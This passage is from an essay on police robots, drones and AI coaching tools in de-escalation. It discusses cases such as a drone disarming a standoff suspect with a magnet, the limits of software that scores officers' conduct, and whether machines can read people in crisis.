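Participants preferred direct, formal replies to indirect, chummy ones. They also expected the robot to be less polite about worse misconduct, in line with a principle researchers call proportionality. In an armed encounter, proportionality could lead the robot to mirror the officer. If its rebukes grew harsher as the officer's insults did, the man would hear both of them escalate. Mott recommends a limited version of proportionality that keeps to direct, formal language. A police robot could go further by repeating one short sentence in a level tone and alerting a supervisor if the abuse got worse.

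People disagree about whether a robot should object at all. In a separate survey by Mott about replies to sexist language, some participants thought everyone on a team had a duty to respond, while others thought it depended on a person's role. Some accepted a harsh reply if it protected a bystander. The survey left out threats and references to violence to avoid harming participants, so it does not cover the conduct that would matter most in a police encounter.

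Officers may not welcome a robot's criticism either. Fan, Korivand and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Law Enforcement Officers’ Expectations and Attitudes About Communication Robots*, collected 37 questionnaires from officers, held focus groups with 14, and found general scepticism and low trust. An officer who already distrusts the robot could become angrier if it corrected her in front of a suspect, so a message in her earpiece might work better.

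When the man is the one swearing, the robot does not need to object, because insults do not hurt it. Objecting could also provoke him, and the psychiatric guidance warns against provoking an agitated person.

### Time, distance and a magnet

A machine can also help during a standoff. Police robots can negotiate with suspects and deliver supplies, according to Built In's *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force*. If the robot only carries a negotiator's voice or a bottle of water to a barricaded man, a person still decides what to say and when to wait.

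The best-documented recent case involved a drone with a magnet in Sacramento County. On 18 June 2026, deputies surrounded a house where a wanted parolee was hiding. Someone had reportedly seen him with a firearm earlier, and he was not answering negotiators, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*. A drone found him motionless in a corner of the garage, with one hand hidden under his body and a knife in the other. Deputies could not tell whether he was dead or waiting to attack.

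During a standoff, a pilot attached a strong magnet to a drone, flew it to within inches of the suspect and lifted a knife out of his hand. NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) reports that the man had an altered level of consciousness and was not lying in wait. A robot dog cleared debris, and deputies then sent in a police dog, which gave him a minor bite.

By taking the man's knife, the drone removed a danger that might have led deputies to shoot him, but it did not calm him, as he was barely conscious. His failure to react also gave them evidence about his condition. Even with this information and the extra time, they used a dog on him, though he may have needed a medic more. Their caution was understandable, because his other hand had been out of sight and he might have had a gun.

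The drone was a $999 hobby model that the pilot flew by hand, according to DroneXL (2026). The sheriff's office did not explain whether the pilot had improvised or followed a written policy. The difference matters because a pilot in another standoff could touch a man who is awake and startle him into using a knife.

Other police drones have given officers time in simpler ways. Police1's *From rescues to SWAT standoffs* describes a Denver search in which a drone's downdraft moved a curtain and revealed a man, who then surrendered. In Chaffee County, Colorado, a drone found two wanted people in a crawl space, so the team did not have to send an officer in or force them out with chemical agents. A company that sells drones to police sponsored the series, and the article describes only successes.

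Not everyone surrenders when they see a drone. Another man barricaded in a Sacramento County home shot one down before deputies detained him (CBS News, *Suspect barricaded in Sacramento County home detained after shooting down drone*). The drone may have taken a bullet meant for a deputy, or it may have provoked a shot the man would not otherwise have fired. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to compare similar standoffs with and without drones. They would also have to count police use of force, since distance can make an operator more willing to use it.

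*Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026) extends the case for distance, arguing that fewer face-to-face encounters would mean less police misconduct. That could be true of routine traffic fines, but it is less convincing for someone in crisis, who may eventually need a person to come closer.

### Coaching the officer

Software could also calm an encounter by improving how the officer talks. It would first have to recognise good conduct. *Artificial intelligence in police research* tested this with body-camera footage from Virginia Beach, where an earlier trial had randomly assigned officers to take a de-escalation course immediately or a year later. People who watched hundreds of clips found that trained officers more often tried to start a personal conversation and less often repeated commands. The trained officers also showed somewhat more empathy, though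 that difference was only marginally significant.

The researchers then ran the same footage through TrustStat, a commercial program that rates officers' respect, calm, tone, clarity and rapport. The program had no information about who had taken the course, but it scored trained officers higher for respect, calm and tone. This broadly supported the human observers' conclusion that the course had improved how officers communicated. Neither analysis showed that members of the public became calmer.

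The program's scores agreed only loosely with the human observations. The correlation between repeating commands and the respect score was −0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. The correlation between empathy and respect was 0.22, which accounts for about 5%. Such scores can reveal a difference between two groups over hundreds of clips, but they are too unreliable to show that an officer handled a single call badly.

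Polis Solutions, which makes TrustStat, also designed the course, so the company's software was scoring the company's own training. The company refused to explain how the program calculates its scores, citing trade secrets. The separate human observations make the result more credible, but a department that bought the software alone would not have them.

A badly chosen score could encourage escalation. TrustStat's clarity score rose when officers gave more commands and fell when observers noted empathy, so a department that rewarded high clarity scores might teach its officers to give more commands. Repetition is also difficult to score. The observers counted repeated commands as a weakness, while the psychiatric experts expect to repeat a message many times. But the experts listen between repetitions, and a program that only counted repeated words would miss this.

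TrustStat scored these encounters after they ended, to measure the training rather than coach anyone. Pierce and colleagues suggest a similar use, in which a machine picks out key moments from a recording for the team to discuss. Pierce told Allen, in *York study imagines future of crisis response*, that engineers should focus on robots that assist with de-escalation rather than act independently.

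A live AI coach would have to speak while an officer was already listening to the man in front of her, her colleagues and her radio. It might help most during a long standoff, with a short prompt such as "You have given that order four times. Ask him a question."

A coach that leaves decisions to the officer would suit the participants in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026). They rated only three of 13 police uses of AI above medium risk, and consistently distinguished tools that inform human judgement from tools that might displace it. But Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, note that AI can introduce errors into reports even when officers review them. An officer in the middle of an encounter has much less time to check a coach's advice.

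### Does calming someone take human judgement?

*Why police robots will not become human-like*, a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, argues that reading fear, confusion or illness takes judgement that machines lack. This is a serious objection to letting a robot decide for itself how to treat someone. A man who ignores an order may be defiant, terrified, deaf or dangerously ill, and each calls for a different response.

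Pierce and colleagues offered some support for this view in 2023. They wrote that software was still worse than people at estimating emotions from words, voice and appearance. They also found existing scales of agitation too vague for a machine. One scale separates people who curse "mildly" from those who curse "viciously", and telling them apart takes experience of how people sound.

Some of that evidence is now out of date. Language models now routinely handle the open-ended conversation that the York team saw as a major hurdle. In Maier and colleagues' charity experiment, people rated a chatbot as more trustworthy and more convincing than human advisers. A current model could probably also tell mild swearing from vicious swearing in a transcript. But the man in the Sacramento garage gave no answer, unlike people discussing a donation, who explain what they are thinking.

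Human judgement fails too. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) cites a case in Sweden in which three police officers shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun. It also describes a hypothetical police drone that makes a similar mistake and fires a Taser at a woman playing with replica weapons. A fair comparison therefore sets the machine against the officers who would otherwise decide, not against a perfect judge.

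A machine can also do some good without knowing what is wrong with someone. Suppose a stern warning would do a man 3 units of harm if he is frightened, and failing to warn him would do 1 unit if he is trying to intimidate the officer. The robot should warn him only if the probability that he is trying to intimidate her is above 75%, because at 75% the expected harms are equal (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1). Below that, it should give him space. The drone in Sacramento likewise removed the knife before anyone knew why the man was silent.

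This reply has limits, because giving someone space can be the wrong choice. If the person is bleeding or has a hostage, someone may die during the wait, and somebody has to recognise that. The objection is therefore strong against a robot that handles a crisis alone, but weak against a machine that gives people time to use their own judgement.

To answer the objection fully, a developer would have to show that the machine reads people at least as well as officers do. Researchers could test both on the same footage of people whose condition doctors later established, including some who were drunk, deaf, diabetic or psychotic. They should count missed illnesses separately from missed attacks, because a combined count could hide a dangerous weakness in detecting either.

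The developer would also have to show that people calm down when the machine acts on its reading. A trial could begin with trained actors and then move to low-risk calls. Software would choose the robot's words in some encounters, and a human negotiator would choose them in others, speaking through the same robot and synthetic voice. Any difference in injuries or police use of force would then come from the choice of words, not from the robot's appearance.
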